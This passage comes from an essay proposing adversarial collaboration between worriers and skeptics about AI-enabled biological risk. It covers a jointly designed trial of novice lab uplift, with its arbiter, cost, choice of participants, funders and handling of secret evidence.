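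The arbiter could be a statistician with no public position on AI and biological risk. Isch and colleagues describe an arbiter who hid the experimental conditions from herself before analysing the data, and this one could do the same. The arbiter would also record how likely each side would consider the other's view to be after each possible result. Both sides would sign a list of questions the trial doesn't address, such as how an attacker would obtain materials or work in secret, so that neither could later present the result as a verdict on biological weapons as a whole.

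At Active Site's average cost per participant, a study of 600 people would cost about $7.4 million. The real figure would probably be lower, since one task should take less time than five, but the study would still be an expensive way to answer one question.

### Objections and replies

Both authors assume in the draft agreement that the important question is what a beginner can do at a bench with a chatbot, and they might never notice this weakness because they share it. A critic who thinks real weapons programmes succeed or fail through organisation and teamwork would reject the question, and a joint paper could make the assumption look settled. One participant in the survey by Isch and colleagues disliked how the method "pushes the idea that there are two (and only two) 'sides'".

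The best response is to include that critic as a third party with a vote on the design and space for a dissent. Clark, Isch and colleagues, in *Assume a can opener*, suggest a more ambitious version, in which rival teams identify the conditions under which each theory has an advantage. They consider this especially important in debates with high policy stakes. In biology, the conditions might include whether people work alone or in teams and whether they have trained staff. Testing every combination in a laboratory would cost too much, but the parties could choose the two or three on which their predictions differ most, and they would at least have to explain why they left out the rest.

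The choice of who speaks for each side can also shape the result. In the collaboration on AI risk, the search for worriers began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the project's funder. Nine of the 11 skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts in the field, so the two sides differed in background as well as opinion. The organisers also asked the skeptics to read material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended, and most of the skeptics attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The skeptics put in more hours and received more teaching than one would expect if the organisers had wanted to protect their views, which makes it more striking how little those views changed.

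Organisers can reduce this problem by asking each side to name the opponent it considers most able, and by publishing the names of groups that declined. Refusals are likely, as *Keep your enemies close* acknowledges that researchers are often reluctant at first. Isch and colleagues suspect that people with weak theories are the most reluctant. They propose that if a leading figure refuses, organisers invite that person's less prominent colleagues. A colleague may know the arguments equally well and have less reputation to protect, but the leading figure can then disown the result.

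A more discouraging objection is that joint studies may settle only small points. Kahneman and Hertwig ended by discussing the effect of extra items in a questionnaire, and the best question in the AI-risk project was expected to remove about a twentieth of the disagreement. Opponents will choose minor questions if they accept only tests that don't threaten their main beliefs.

Even if neither side changed its mind, company staff and officials with no fixed opinion could learn a lot from a test that both sides approved. The draft agreement concerns one narrow question, but people on both sides of the debate over tacit knowledge often rely on their answers to it. Mellers and colleagues judged success by surprising results and new hypotheses, and did not require agreement. That standard is too generous for policy, because a surprising result is not enough for a company to decide what to do.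 A better measure is whether the study rules out a claim that someone was using to justify a decision.

Slowness is a related problem. Cogitate took seven years from first plans to publication, and an AI model may have several successors within one year. Opponents could negotiate the agreement once and reuse it for new models, changing only the named date, but they would need to check that the comparison arm and the concessions still made sense as more people became used to AI.

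Neutral funders are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum's members sell AI systems, and Sentinel Bio exists because its supporters take catastrophic biological risk seriously. The problem is smaller outside this field but still present. The Templeton World Charity Foundation funded Cogitate, according to McGill University's *Landmark collaboration probes the foundations of consciousness*. It also supported the survey by Isch and colleagues, so the main survey of participants' experience shares a funder with the method's most prominent example.

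Two funders with opposed interests may work in place of a neutral one, provided neither controls the design or the decision to publish. Active Site's trial partly achieved this, but an AI company and a biosecurity foundation don't reliably have opposed interests, because both may have reasons to treat the risk as serious. A joint trial would need money set aside for the skeptics' own researchers and statistician, perhaps from a public science agency, so that the skeptics could check the design without depending on the worriers' funders.

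Secrecy makes joint studies difficult. A worrier may know of a dangerous method or an unpublished result and refuse to discuss it with someone who has no security clearance. Many skeptics are academics, foreign citizens or independent writers who could not get a clearance. A project that admitted only cleared people might select for those who already accept a government's view of the threat.

The draft trial mostly avoids this difficulty because all its materials are harmless and its whole protocol can be public. Worriers with secret evidence can still use it to decide what to predict. If it shows that AI gives beginners a large advantage, they should be willing to forecast a large gain in cell culture, or to name another harmless task on which the gain would appear. They can't then dismiss a null result by citing evidence they never based a prediction on.

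Some claims, such as a claim about one specific route to a weapon, have no harmless equivalent. For these, skeptics without clearance could nominate a cleared person they trust, who would join the design team and publish a short statement on whether the test was fair. This would be weaker than open criticism, because outsiders would have to trust one person's judgment, but better than a closed study in which everyone who read the evidence had been worried from the start.
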